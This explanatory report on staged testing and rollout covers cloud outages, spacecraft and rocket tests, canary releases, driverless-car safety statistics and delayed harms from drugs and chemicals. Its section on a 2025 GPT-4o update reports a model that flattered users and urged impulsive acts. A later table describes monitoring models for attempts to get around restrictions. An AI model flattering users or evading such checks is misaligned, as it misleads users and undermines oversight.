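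"Metastable Failures in the Wild" (2022) examines 22 failures at 11 organisations, drawn from a search of hundreds of public incident reports. In a metastable failure, a system stays overloaded even after the original trigger is gone. At least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in a decade were of this kind. Retries, which engineers add to make systems more reliable, sustained more than half of the failures studied. In over 55% of cases, engineers had to cut the load directly to recover.

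An AWS outage in October 2025 followed this pattern. It began when two copies of a program that managed internet addresses got out of step and one deleted the records for DynamoDB, a database service that other AWS services depend on, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* reports database errors from 11:48 pm to 2:40 am.

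But the system that manages AWS's physical servers had been unable to reach the database, and thousands of its time-limited claims on servers had expired. When the database came back, the system tried to renew them all. According to Panto's *Inside AWS Latest Outage*, the backlog was so large that the system made no progress until engineers restricted incoming work and restarted many of its machines, at around 5:28 am. This part of the outage lasted almost three hours after the database had recovered. Other faults followed, and the whole outage ended at 2:20 pm.

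Not every failure under load sustains itself. *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series* (Hochstein, 2026) describes an almost eight-hour outage in August at GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Traffic reached a new peak, and a helper program hit its limit. The system that automatically adds capacity was monitoring the main service instead of the helper, so it didn't add capacity correctly.

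A test at normal peak load can't rule out a metastable failure, and neither can a canary release during a quiet hour. In the example above, the service would handle 800 requests a second indefinitely if nothing disturbed it. Testers have to apply a realistic load and then disturb the system. Huang and colleagues found that the result depends on the disturbance's size and duration, and they reproduced several kinds of metastable failure in small example programs. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues combine mathematical models, simulators and emulated services to predict when a service becomes vulnerable. These tools work best on feedback loops that engineers already suspect. Bronson and colleagues call protection against unknown ones an open problem.

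### Flight: Boeing's Starliner

Boeing tested Starliner's software in segments, partly because a continuous simulation from launch to docking would have taken more than a day. The capsule made its first flight to orbit, without a crew, on 20 December 2019. Its clock was 11 hours wrong because it had read the time from its rocket too early in the countdown. After separating from the rocket, it fired its thrusters as if it were in a later part of the mission and used so much propellant that it could not reach the International Space Station.

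Boeing's simulation of the launch had ended at separation, just before the wrong time would have had any effect. The company later acknowledged that a longer run, through the first engine burn in orbit, would have revealed the error. Engineers rechecked the rest of the software during the flight and found a second mistake, which could have made the discarded service module hit the capsule before re-entry. They corrected this mistake a few hours before landing.

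Starliner first carried astronauts in June 2024. As it approached the station, five of its 28 small manoeuvring thrusters stopped working, although four later recovered. The thrusters sit close to larger engines inside enclosed housings, where heat builds up. That summer, engineers in New Mexico repeated the mission's firings with a thruster on the ground. They found that a Teflon seal could swell in the heat and restrict the flow of propellant. NASA brought the capsule back empty in September, and its two astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule the following March.

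Engineers reproduced the problem in the ground test once they knew which sequence of firings to use. Some thrusters had also failed on an uncrewed flight in 2022, so the programme had a warning, much as T2 had from its early batches. In February 2026, NASA published an investigation that blamed gaps in hardware testing and poor leadership decisions. The agency classed the crewed flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, even though nobody was hurt.

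### Stage by stage or all at once

If some faults appear only in flight, engineers have to decide how much of a new rocket to fly first. Wernher von Braun's team at NASA preferred to add one live stage at a time. The first flights of its Saturn I rocket had a live first stage and dummy upper stages.

In 1963, George Mueller, the head of NASA's crewed flight programme, decided that testing the Saturn V Moon rocket one stage at a time would take too long. He ordered an "all-up" test instead, with all three stages and the spacecraft working on the first flight.

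Suppose each stage of a three-stage rocket has an 80% chance of working. If each flight adds one new stage, the third stage can't run before the third launch. In an all-up test, it has a 64% chance of running on the first launch, because the two stages below it must both work. The disadvantage is a 20% chance that the first stage fails and destroys two expensive upper stages before they can run. Faults can also be harder to trace when everything is new.

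The first Saturn V flew almost perfectly in November 1967, but the second, Apollo 6, had several faults in April 1968. About two minutes after launch, it shook lengthways for some 30 seconds at around five cycles a second. Engineers call this pogo, after the pogo stick. A small change in thrust makes the rocket stretch and compress, which changes the pressure in the propellant lines and so changes the thrust again. If the rocket's natural frequency is close to that of the lines and engines, the shaking grows. A stage fastened to a test stand doesn't vibrate like a complete rocket in flight, and the rocket's natural frequency changes as it burns propellant.

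Two of the five second-stage engines then shut down early. A small fuel line had broken in one engine, and crossed wires had sent a shutdown command to the other, which was working normally. The third stage later failed to restart, probably because a similar fuel line broke. In ground tests, air had condensed and frozen on the flexible part of these lines and damped their vibration. In space there was no air to freeze, so the lines shook until they broke. Engineers confirmed this by making lines fail in a vacuum chamber. An inspector could have found the crossed wires before the flight.

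NASA strengthened the fuel lines and put pockets of helium in the first stage's oxygen system to absorb the pressure changes. It tested these repairs on the ground, and the next Saturn V carried three astronauts around the Moon in December 1968.

SpaceX also tested its Starship rocket as a complete vehicle, but it expected to lose some. On the first full-system flight, in April 2023, the rocket lost several engines and then control, and the flight ended after about four minutes. On the fourth, in June 2024, both stages made a controlled descent to the sea. On the fifth, the launch tower caught the returning first stage.

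SpaceX then redesigned the upper stage and lost it on three flights in a row in 2025. The company concluded that a vibration several times stronger in flight than in ground tests probably caused the first loss. The vibration put extra stress on the propulsion system, and leaking propellant caught fire. The other two losses had different causes. The next two flights, the tenth and eleventh, completed their planned descents in August and October 2025.

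The three losses also show that when everything is tested in one flight, an early fault can hide all the later ones. SpaceX had planned heat-shield experiments for re-entry on all three flights, but each upper stage broke up or lost control before it could provide the data, so the company had to wait until August for results.

NASA had already fired the Saturn V's stages on the ground, and all-up testing mainly reduced the number of launches. SpaceX built vehicles quickly, flew them without crews and relied on flights to find many of the faults. SpaceX's approach makes sense only if the vehicles are cheap enough to lose, they send back enough data to explain each loss, and the people below are safe from debris. Both programmes made quick progress, but how much time Mueller's decision saved is a matter of judgement, because there was no second Saturn V programme that added one stage at a time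 to compare it with.

### The designs that scaled without trouble

Collections of accidents can't show how often scaling up goes wrong, because people rarely investigate successes. Chemists regularly move reactions from a flask to a factory, and cities open footbridges that never sway. CSB counted 167 serious accidents with reactive chemicals in the United States between 1980 and mid-2001, but calculating a failure rate would also require the number of processes that ran safely. The list of swaying bridges likewise excludes those that stayed still, and it probably omits many that swayed slightly but never carried a crowd large enough to make them sway badly. Huang and colleagues' study covers cloud outages severe enough for companies to publish reports on them, so it leaves out overloads that engineers stopped within minutes.

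A well-investigated case can still help someone choose a test. Engineers can calculate the critical number of pedestrians above which a new footbridge may sway, and send more than that number across before it opens, without knowing what share of footbridges sway.

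## Canary releases and staged rollout of software and AI models

A company that runs a website can test a new version on a small share of its real users while everyone else stays on the old one. This is useful because a realistic test crowd is hard to assemble. Engineers call the small group the canary, after the birds miners took underground because dangerous gases affected them sooner than people. In a staged rollout, the company then releases the new version to larger and larger groups, deciding at each step whether to continue, pause or withdraw it.

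### How a canary release works

Google's *Canarying Releases* explains why the company doesn't rely on testing alone. Most of its incidents begin when someone releases new software or a new configuration, and no test environment matches the live service exactly. A canary release goes roughly as follows:

1. Engineers choose a part of the service to receive the new version, such as 5% of traffic. It should get a similar mix of requests to the rest.
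2. They decide how long to run it. A team that releases every day can't run a week-long canary, and a canary at a quiet hour probably won't reveal faults that appear only under heavy load. Google strongly advises running one canary at a time, because two can distort each other's results.
3. They keep a control group on the old version over the same period. If they compared Monday's new version with Sunday's old one, they could mistake the start of the working week for an effect of the release.
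4. They pick at most a dozen or so measures that reflect what users notice, such as failed requests and slow answers. Processor use is a poor choice, because it can rise without harming anyone.
5. They define how much worse than the control group the canary can be before it fails.
6. If it fails, they roll back, which means restoring the old version. If it passes, they move on to a larger group, where they can also use measures that need more data.

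*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a Google program that automatically compares the canary with the control group and returns a pass or a fail. The program needs at least five minutes of data, and it evaluated hundreds of thousands of changes a day.

A single failed check fails the whole release, so more checks mean more false alarms. If a good release has a 5% chance of failing each of twelve independent checks, it has a 46% chance of failing at least one. The program reduces false alarms by learning which failures are normal for a service and ignoring them. But Davidovič and Beyer warn that if engineers keep retrying a release with a dangerous fault, the program eventually treats that fault as normal too.

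### The arithmetic of a small group

In Google's example, a faulty release fails 20% of requests. If the company gives it to everyone, one request in five fails. If it gives the release to 5% of traffic, the overall failure rate is:

0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01, or 1%

A 1% rise in errors can be hard to distinguish from ordinary errors on a graph of the whole service, so engineers have to plot the canary and the control group separately.

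Canary releases help a company keep its promises about availability, because a faulty release reaches only a small share of traffic. A promise of 99.9% availability over 30 days allows about 43 minutes of complete failure. A release that fails every request and takes half an hour to withdraw uses up 30 of those minutes if it receives all traffic, but only the equivalent of 1.5 minutes if it receives 5%.

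A canary that receives few requests is more likely to miss rare faults. If one request in 10,000 triggers a fault, the rule of three gives about 30,000 requests for a 95% chance of triggering it in the canary. A service that handles 1,000 requests a second sends 50 a second to a 5% canary, which reaches 30,000 in ten minutes. With the same 5% share, a service that handles ten requests a second needs almost 17 hours.

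Engineers also have to notice the fault when it occurs. One occurrence may be enough if the fault crashes the program in an unusual way. But if it produces an ordinary error, and the old version already fails one request in 1,000, the canary will produce about 30 errors even without the fault, give or take five or six, and the fault will add three. To tell the versions apart with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing the fault, the canary would need about 1.1 million requests, which takes more than six hours at 50 a second.

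### CrowdStrike's missing field

CrowdStrike sells security software whose "sensor" runs partly in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, so it can block malicious programs. On 19 July 2024, an update to the sensor crashed millions of computers. The update was a data file with new rules for detecting attacks and contained no program code.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in a feature the company had added in February. The feature's definition had 21 fields for a detection rule to examine, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.

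The mismatch stayed hidden because every rule used in testing had a wildcard in field 21. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. The feature passed 12 automated test cases and a separate stress test. CrowdStrike then sent customers several sets of rules that also had wildcards in field 21, and these worked too.

One of the new rules in July specified a value for field 21. The sensor had no such value, so it read past the end of the list in memory and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike had checked the new rules automatically, but on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values.

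CrowdStrike did not release this type of file in stages. If it had, a canary release to a few hundred machines, watched for a few minutes, would probably have revealed the problem, because a computer with the new file crashed the next time Windows sent the sensor the relevant kind of notification.

But the earlier sets of rules were already running on customers' computers without exposing the fault, so CrowdStrike wouldn't have found it by releasing them in stages. Like the 174 batches made at T2 before the explosion, they were used at full scale but never created the dangerous condition. A company therefore can't assume that a new file is safe because earlier files of the same type worked. It has to release each new file in stages, since any of them may be the first to use some part of the program.

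A reviewer could also have found this fault by comparing two numbers. On the day of the crash, CrowdStrike wrote a check that compares them automatically whenever engineers build the sensor. The company also made the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it, and added tests with a specific value in every field. It introduced staged deployment and gave customers more control over when they receive these files.

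### Cloudflare's instant changes

Cloudflare runs a network that delivers websites and protects them from attacks. In 2025 it released new software in stages, but it could send configuration changes (new settings and data files) to its whole network within seconds. Two such changes caused large outages less than three weeks apart.

Cloudflare (2025) traces the first outage, on 18 November, to a change in database permissions, which engineers were rolling out one part of the database at a time. Every five minutes, another program queried this database to build a file of traits that help to recognise automated visitors. When the query ran on an updated part, it returned duplicates, and the file grew from about 60 traits to more than the 200 that Cloudflare's servers could accept. Software on the servers crashed, and websites began returning errors at 11:28 UTC. Most traffic was flowing normally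 again by 14:30.

The engineers had rolled out the database change in stages, but not the file built from it, so updating part of one database disrupted websites around the world. The gradual update also made the fault harder to diagnose. Good and bad files alternated, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and the engineers at first suspected an attack.

The outage on 5 December began during urgent work on a serious security flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. According to Cloudflare (2025), its engineers were releasing a change in stages to let the company's firewall inspect larger requests. During the rollout, they noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, so they turned it off using a system that updates every server within seconds. Turning it off triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years in an older version of the software.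 The outage lasted 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

The engineers had followed the standard procedure for a "killswitch" meant to disable misbehaving rules quickly. They had used the killswitch successfully several times, but never on this type of rule.

Two weeks later, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) set out a plan to release configuration changes the way software is released. Changes would go first to employees' traffic and then to growing percentages of customers, starting with those on free plans. If a metric went wrong at any stage, the system would roll back the change automatically. Cloudflare said near-instant changes were useful in many cases but "rarely necessary". It aimed to finish the work by the end of March 2026.

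In spring 2026, Cloudflare announced that the work was complete. Most internal configuration changes now go out gradually, and where possible, software that receives an unreadable file keeps using the last good one. Cloudflare expects that if the November file went out today, the system would detect the problem while it affected only a small percentage of traffic.

The company has also written coding rules that AI reviewers apply to all its code, and it believes these rules would have stopped the faulty code behind both outages. They probably would have, but its engineers wrote them after learning what had gone wrong, so this doesn't show how many unfamiliar faults the reviewers will catch.

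### The GPT-4o update that users liked

Error counts work well for software that either answers a request or fails, but they are less useful for an AI model, which can give a harmful answer without any technical error.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the new version flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and urged them to act impulsively. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and such ratings can favour agreeable answers.

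Before releasing the model, OpenAI ran safety checks and offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared sets of questions. Expert testers talked to the model, and a small number of users tried it in an A/B test. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some of the experts thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test that measured it. OpenAI released the model on the basis of the positive results.

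The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A bigger A/B test would probably not have helped OpenAI detect the sycophancy in GPT‑4o. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even 0.1% of them would have been 500,000 people. The problem was that OpenAI measured what users liked, and people often like flattery. Its A/B tests also looked at thumbs-up ratings, which had helped train the model, so the tests were not an independent check. Robot engineers have the same problem when they repeatedly use a second simulator to choose between policies.

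In this case, people's impressions from talking to the model were a better warning than data from a limited release. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block a release over bad behaviour even when the A/B results are good. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase in which users could try some models early and give direct feedback.

### OpenAI's gates for new models

A company's own staff may use a model for weeks before the company is ready to run an A/B test. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, therefore applies staging to development as well as release, dividing a model's progress into research, employee use and public use. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to each new stage.

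A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), gives more detail on what the model can reach and what OpenAI checks:

| Stage | Where the model works | Main checks before this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated computers with no live internet access during training | OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it can't yet count on the model to behave well |
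| Employees | The internet, Slack messages, source code and other internal systems | Does the model try to get around restrictions? Can monitors detect unsafe actions? |
| Public | A much wider range of users and tasks, including people trying to cause harm | More safety tests, a review of alerts from employees' use and, for the most capable models, tests by outsiders |

Before employees get access to a new model, OpenAI runs tests, some of which replay records of past work with Codex, its programming assistant, to see how the model tends to behave. This is a form of simulation, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists "deployment simulation" among the company's methods.

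Releasing an AI model to employees first is like a canary release in that the group is small, but a failure could do more damage. A faulty web page in a typical canary inconveniences the few people who see it, whereas a model with access to source code and internal systems could harm the whole company. OpenAI describes the move to employees as a major change in risk and monitors all use of its frontier models at this stage. Few employees are likely to try to misuse the model, so a clean record among them is weak evidence about deliberate misuse by the public, which is one reason to bring in outside testers.

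A gate also requires more judgement than a canary. Engineers can see whether a canary fails more requests than the control group, but OpenAI has to decide whether its evidence about a model is good enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes the evidence the company would like, a structured argument about risk similar to those used in aviation and nuclear power. It calls such arguments an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI is hard.

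The reviews sometimes delay a model. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, among others, because it needed more time to meet safety standards. The company also paused training of its most capable models for part of the autumn. But OpenAI sets the standards and profits from releasing the models.

### What a canary misses

Some harms take longer to appear than the canary runs. If a new version of a program leaks 1% of a computer's memory every hour, it can pass an hour-long canary and run out of memory four days later. Google advises running a canary for at least as long as the service takes to finish one job, which may be much longer for video encoding than for answering a web request. People also change how they use a product. OpenAI first attributed the GPT-4o failure to concentrating on short-term feedback without fully considering how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time (*Sycophancy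 in GPT-4o*, 2025, reposted on its user forum).

A canary can also miss a fault that has a rare trigger, and extra traffic helps only if some of it contains the trigger. A million requests in March won't reveal a fault in how a program closes its accounts in December. Running CrowdStrike's earlier rules on any number of computers would not have exposed the missing value, because none of those rules used it.

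Other faults appear only when most users have the new version. Suppose a service's database normally runs at 60% of its capacity, and a new version sends it twice as many queries. With 5% of traffic on the new version, the load is 63%. The database reaches its limit when about two-thirds of the traffic has moved over, and a full rollout would require 120% of its capacity. Because the canary and the control group share the database, both slow down together, and comparing them may not reveal the problem. Engineers therefore need to monitor the total load as well. If the overload becomes a metastable failure, restoring the old version may not end it.

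Restoring the old version also can't undo everything the new one did. A faulty release might charge customers twice, expose private data or save records in a form that the old version can't read. Google notes that its calculation of the harm a canary can do covers only lost availability and not, for example, a data leak. Even a crash can be hard to reverse. CrowdStrike's sensor starts while Windows is still loading, and a computer that keeps crashing at that point may be unable to download a corrected file. Ten days after the update, the number of sensors online was back to about 99% of its previous level.

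When a mistake would be hard to undo, engineers can sometimes send copies of real requests to the new version and discard its answers. Google calls this "teeing". Users never see the new version's mistakes, but the copies can still disturb the live service if both versions share stored data.

### Urgent security fixes

Staging a security update leaves the customers who receive it later exposed to attack for longer. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare built fast ways to update their systems because attackers change their methods quickly and a late update may be useless.

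How long to wait depends on the cost of each hour's delay and on how likely a bad update is. If one rushed update in 1,000 caused an outage that cost $100 million, a staged rollout that prevented such outages would be worth an average of $100,000 per update. A company should then accept a delay of up to five hours if attackers cause $20,000 of damage for every hour that customers wait, but only six minutes if they cause $1 million an hour.

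Even six minutes can be enough to find a severe fault. Automatic alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident three minutes after the December change, and a single notification from Windows was enough for the CrowdStrike file to crash a computer. A company in a hurry can therefore shorten the later stages but still send the update to a small group first.

In December, Cloudflare rolled out its urgent firewall change in stages. A different change caused the outage. It could have waited, because it only turned off a testing tool that had no effect on customers' traffic.

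## Harms too rare or too slow for a trial to show

A canary release can reveal a bad update in minutes if the fault is common and takes effect immediately. Other harms occur once in hundreds of millions of miles of driving, or decades after exposure. A trial too small or too short to show them produces the same clean record as a trial of a safe product.

### One failure in a billion hours

Critical systems on civil airliners are commonly required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that this is reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a given system over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

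Nobody can confirm a rate that low by testing alone. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also from 1993, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, it would run for ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 units running at once, engineers would expect to wait 114 years for a failure.

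A clean record doesn't help much either. Suppose someone with no prior opinion about a program sees it run for t₀ hours without failing. By Littlewood and Strigini's calculation, the chance that it will run for another t hours is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A thousand clean hours therefore give an even chance of a thousand more. To have an even chance of a billion clean hours, engineers would need to have seen a billion already, or about 114,000 years.

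Fixing each fault as it appears makes a program more reliable, but with diminishing returns, because frequent faults appear first and the rest take longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose total testing time grew almost 12-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

Some software can run through its tests much faster than it will run in use. Butler and Finelli calculate that a program that receives one input a day could in theory be shown to meet their target after 1.3 years of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. Flight control software handles ten or more inputs a second, so there is no idle time between inputs for the tests to skip.

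Engineers can also have separate teams write versions of the same program and use the output that most versions agree on. But an input that makes one version fail is probably a difficult one, so the others are more likely to fail on it too. Mathematical proof does not require waiting for failures, but it applies to a description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. For example, a proof that the guidance software worked at Ariane 4's speeds would not have prevented the loss of Ariane 5.

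A company's past successes are weaker evidence than they seem. For a development method that has produced sufficiently reliable systems in all ten attempts, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success on the next at 11/12, or about 92%. Extremely reliable systems do exist. US telephone switches reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But engineers learned this by running very many of them, long after committing to the design. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 also acknowledges that such reliability is hard to demonstrate by statistical testing.

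### Driverless cars and road deaths

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), made a similar calculation for cars. US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars kill no more than that, a fleet with no deaths would have to drive:

n = ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

To show with 95% confidence that cars cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a trial would need about 275 million miles without a death. The rule of three approximates this distance as three divided by the death rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover it. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles.

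Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. That is just short of the required distance, which is about 272 million miles at the 2025 death rate given in *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026) by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

But Waymo's miles include at least one death. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a turning Waymo, landed in the path of another car and died. The human death rate counts deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include this one. With one death, the required distance rises to about 430 million miles. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

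It has driven far enough to measure more common harms. The approximate numbers of crashes implied by its published rates are:

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,020 | 180 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag opens in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |

These are large reductions, and an outside study supports the general result. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a road safety institute funded by insurers, found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, over about 50 million miles. The institute also warned that the federal reporting system is too poor to monitor a large expansion continuously. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo volunteers its mileage, so nobody can calculate the other companies'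 crash rates.

Waymo's comparison with human drivers counts only crashes on surface streets in which something touches the Waymo. In October 2025, according to Understanding AI, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in a traffic lane. An SUV trying to pass it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto a road below. The comparison leaves this crash out because nothing touched the Waymo. The human figures also leave out vehicles that weren't touched, but a driverless fleet may stop in awkward places more often than people do.

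The mileage calculation also treats each mile as a separate trial, but cars that share software or a control centre can fail together. In April 2026, Apollo Go's driverless taxis stopped across Wuhan, China, some on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. A fleet could drive hundreds of millions of miles before its first failure of this kind.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving before release could not supply enough evidence about deaths. Waymo's record doesn't contradict them, because its miles come from a taxi service that already carries the public.

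### Harm that appears after use has spread

A rare harm can at least happen on the first day. Slow harms have a latency, the time between exposure and the appearance of harm, and during that time more people may start using the product. If the number of people exposed doubles every d years and the harm takes L years to appear, then by the time the first users fall ill the number has grown by a factor of:

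2^(L/d)

Suppose the number of people who have used a product doubles every year, and the product harms 1% of everyone who uses it, even once, but the illness takes five years to appear. If it had 1,000 users five years ago, it has 32,000 today, and ten of them are ill. Dividing ten by 32,000 gives a risk of 0.03%, which is too low by a factor of 32 because 31,000 of the users have not had time to fall ill. If sales stopped today, another 310 people would still become ill.

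Dividing the ten cases by the 1,000 early users gives the right answer, but only someone who already knows the latency would know to do that. The factor is smaller once a product has reached most of its market and growth slows, but by then people may depend on it.

### Diethylstilbestrol

From the 1940s, doctors gave pregnant women diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, to prevent miscarriage. A controlled trial of about 1,600 women at the University of Chicago, published in 1953, found that it didn't work, but many doctors kept prescribing it.

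In April 1971, Arthur Herbst and colleagues in Boston described eight young women with a vaginal cancer that doctors had hardly ever seen at that age. Seven of their mothers had taken DES while pregnant with them. In a comparison group of 32 women of similar age without the cancer, no mother had taken it. That November, the FDA warned doctors against using DES in pregnancy. By then, several million American women and their children had been exposed.

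About one exposed daughter in 1,000 developed the cancer, typically around the age of 20. Roughly 840 women in the Chicago trial took DES, so they would have had about 400 daughters. Even if the researchers had followed every daughter for 30 years, they would have had only a one-in-three chance of seeing even one case. The Boston doctors noticed the link because the cancer was otherwise so rare. The same number of extra cases of a common cancer would probably have gone unnoticed.

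The trial had no realistic chance of detecting the cancer. It could still have prevented most of the harm, because it showed, 18 years before the warning, that there was no good reason to take the drug.

### Chlorofluorocarbons

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were popular in refrigerators and spray cans because they don't burn and are not very toxic. They would have passed almost any test in a kitchen or a factory, because the harm happened many kilometres overhead.

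In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere because nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. Ultraviolet light there releases their chlorine, and one chlorine atom can then destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone, which shields the surface from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, before anyone had measured a clear loss of ozone.

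In 1985 scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about 40% since the 1970s. Two years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs.

Chemists had warned of ozone loss 11 years before the hole over Antarctica was discovered, but they didn't predict the hole. They had expected a slow, general thinning and had left out reactions on the surface of icy polar clouds. CFCs also last for decades in the air. Antarctic ozone is expected to return to its 1980 level only around 2066, according to a 2022 assessment for the United Nations.

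### Leaded petrol

American companies began selling petrol with added lead in 1923, although doctors had long known that lead was poisonous. Several workers who made the additive died the following year. At a conference called by the US Surgeon General in 1925, the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public.

The Surgeon General appointed a committee, which examined 252 men in Ohio, mostly drivers and garage workers. In early 1926 it reported that it had found no good grounds for banning leaded gasoline. It cautioned that longer experience or wider use might reveal chronic disease, and asked for further studies. The government left most of that research to the industry.

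In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues linked higher lead levels in children's baby teeth to lower scores on intelligence tests. Lead reached almost everyone, but it lowered each child's score by too little for a parent or doctor to notice. Between 1976 and 1980, as refiners put less lead in petrol, the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by about 37%. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

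### Drug trials and substitute measures

Drug companies test new medicines in phases, a staged rollout with formal rules. The trial sizes and lengths below are typical. The last column shows how common a harm must be for a trial at the top of the size range to have a 95% chance of including at least one case, if every participant takes the drug.

| Phase | People | Length | Harm it would probably show |
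|---|---|---|---|
| 1: safety and dose | 20–100 | Months | 1 in 33 |
| 2: early signs of benefit, side effects | Up to about 300 | Months to 2 years | 1 in 100 |
| 3: benefit and harm against a control group | 300–3,000 | 1–4 years | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4: monitoring after approval | Thousands or more | Years | Depends on numbers and reporting |

To get an answer sooner, researchers often use a surrogate, a quick measurement they expect to predict the outcome patients care about. For example, a trial can measure blood pressure instead of counting strokes.

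The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) showed that drugs can suppress a warning sign and still increase deaths. People who have many extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress those beats. Many doctors therefore expected the drugs to save lives. CAST first checked that a drug suppressed the extra beats in each patient, then randomly assigned patients to continue with it or take a placebo.

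The researchers stopped this part of the trial in 1989. Over an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. The drugs had improved the surrogate measure, but they could also trigger fatal heart rhythms. Serious injuries are a better surrogate for road deaths because both come from the same kinds of crash, though a fleet could still have a rare fault whose crashes are mostly fatal.

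Monitoring after approval can miss a drug's harms, as it did with rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx. The FDA approved it in May 1999. In a trial of about 8,000 arthritis patients published in 2000, heart attacks were several times as common on rofecoxib as on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib raised the risk or naproxen lowered it.

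Merck withdrew rofecoxib in September 2004 after a trial that tested whether the drug prevented bowel polyps in 2,586 people. In the trial, 46 people on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo had heart attacks, strokes or similar events. Merck said the difference appeared only after 18 months, but critics disputed this. Peter Jüni and colleagues later pooled the earlier trials and found that the extra risk of heart attack had been visible by the end of 2000.

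David Graham and colleagues estimated in 2005 that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Individual doctors had little chance of noticing the increase, because heart attacks are common among older people who take painkillers and one more does not stand out as the Boston cancers did.

### Early warnings and false alarms

The European Environment Agency collected histories of such harms in *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), including those of DES, CFCs and asbestos. A British factory inspector reported the harm from asbestos dust in 1898, and Britain banned the last common form of asbestos in 1999. A second volume in 2013 added leaded petrol. The agency argued that governments should act on credible warnings before they have full proof, and should keep looking for harm after a product is in use.

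Critics objected that the first volume contained only warnings that turned out to be right. Its cases show that serious harms often had early warnings, but they can't tell a regulator how often an early warning turns out to be right. Suppose 20 of 1,000 new products cause a serious delayed harm, and scientists issue warnings for 16 of those and for 10% of the 980 harmless products. Of the 114 warnings, 98 would be false.

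False alarms can do harm too. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and the vaccine was linked to several hundred cases of a paralysing nerve disease.

Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner replied in the second volume. They had examined 88 cases that critics called false alarms and agreed with the critics on only four, including swine flu. In many of the others, the risk was real or scientists had not settled the question. This weakens the critics' list, but it doesn't show what share of all warnings prove false, because the 88 cases came from people arguing against regulation. A warning that would not justify a ban can still justify a cheap precaution, such as measuring blood lead every year.

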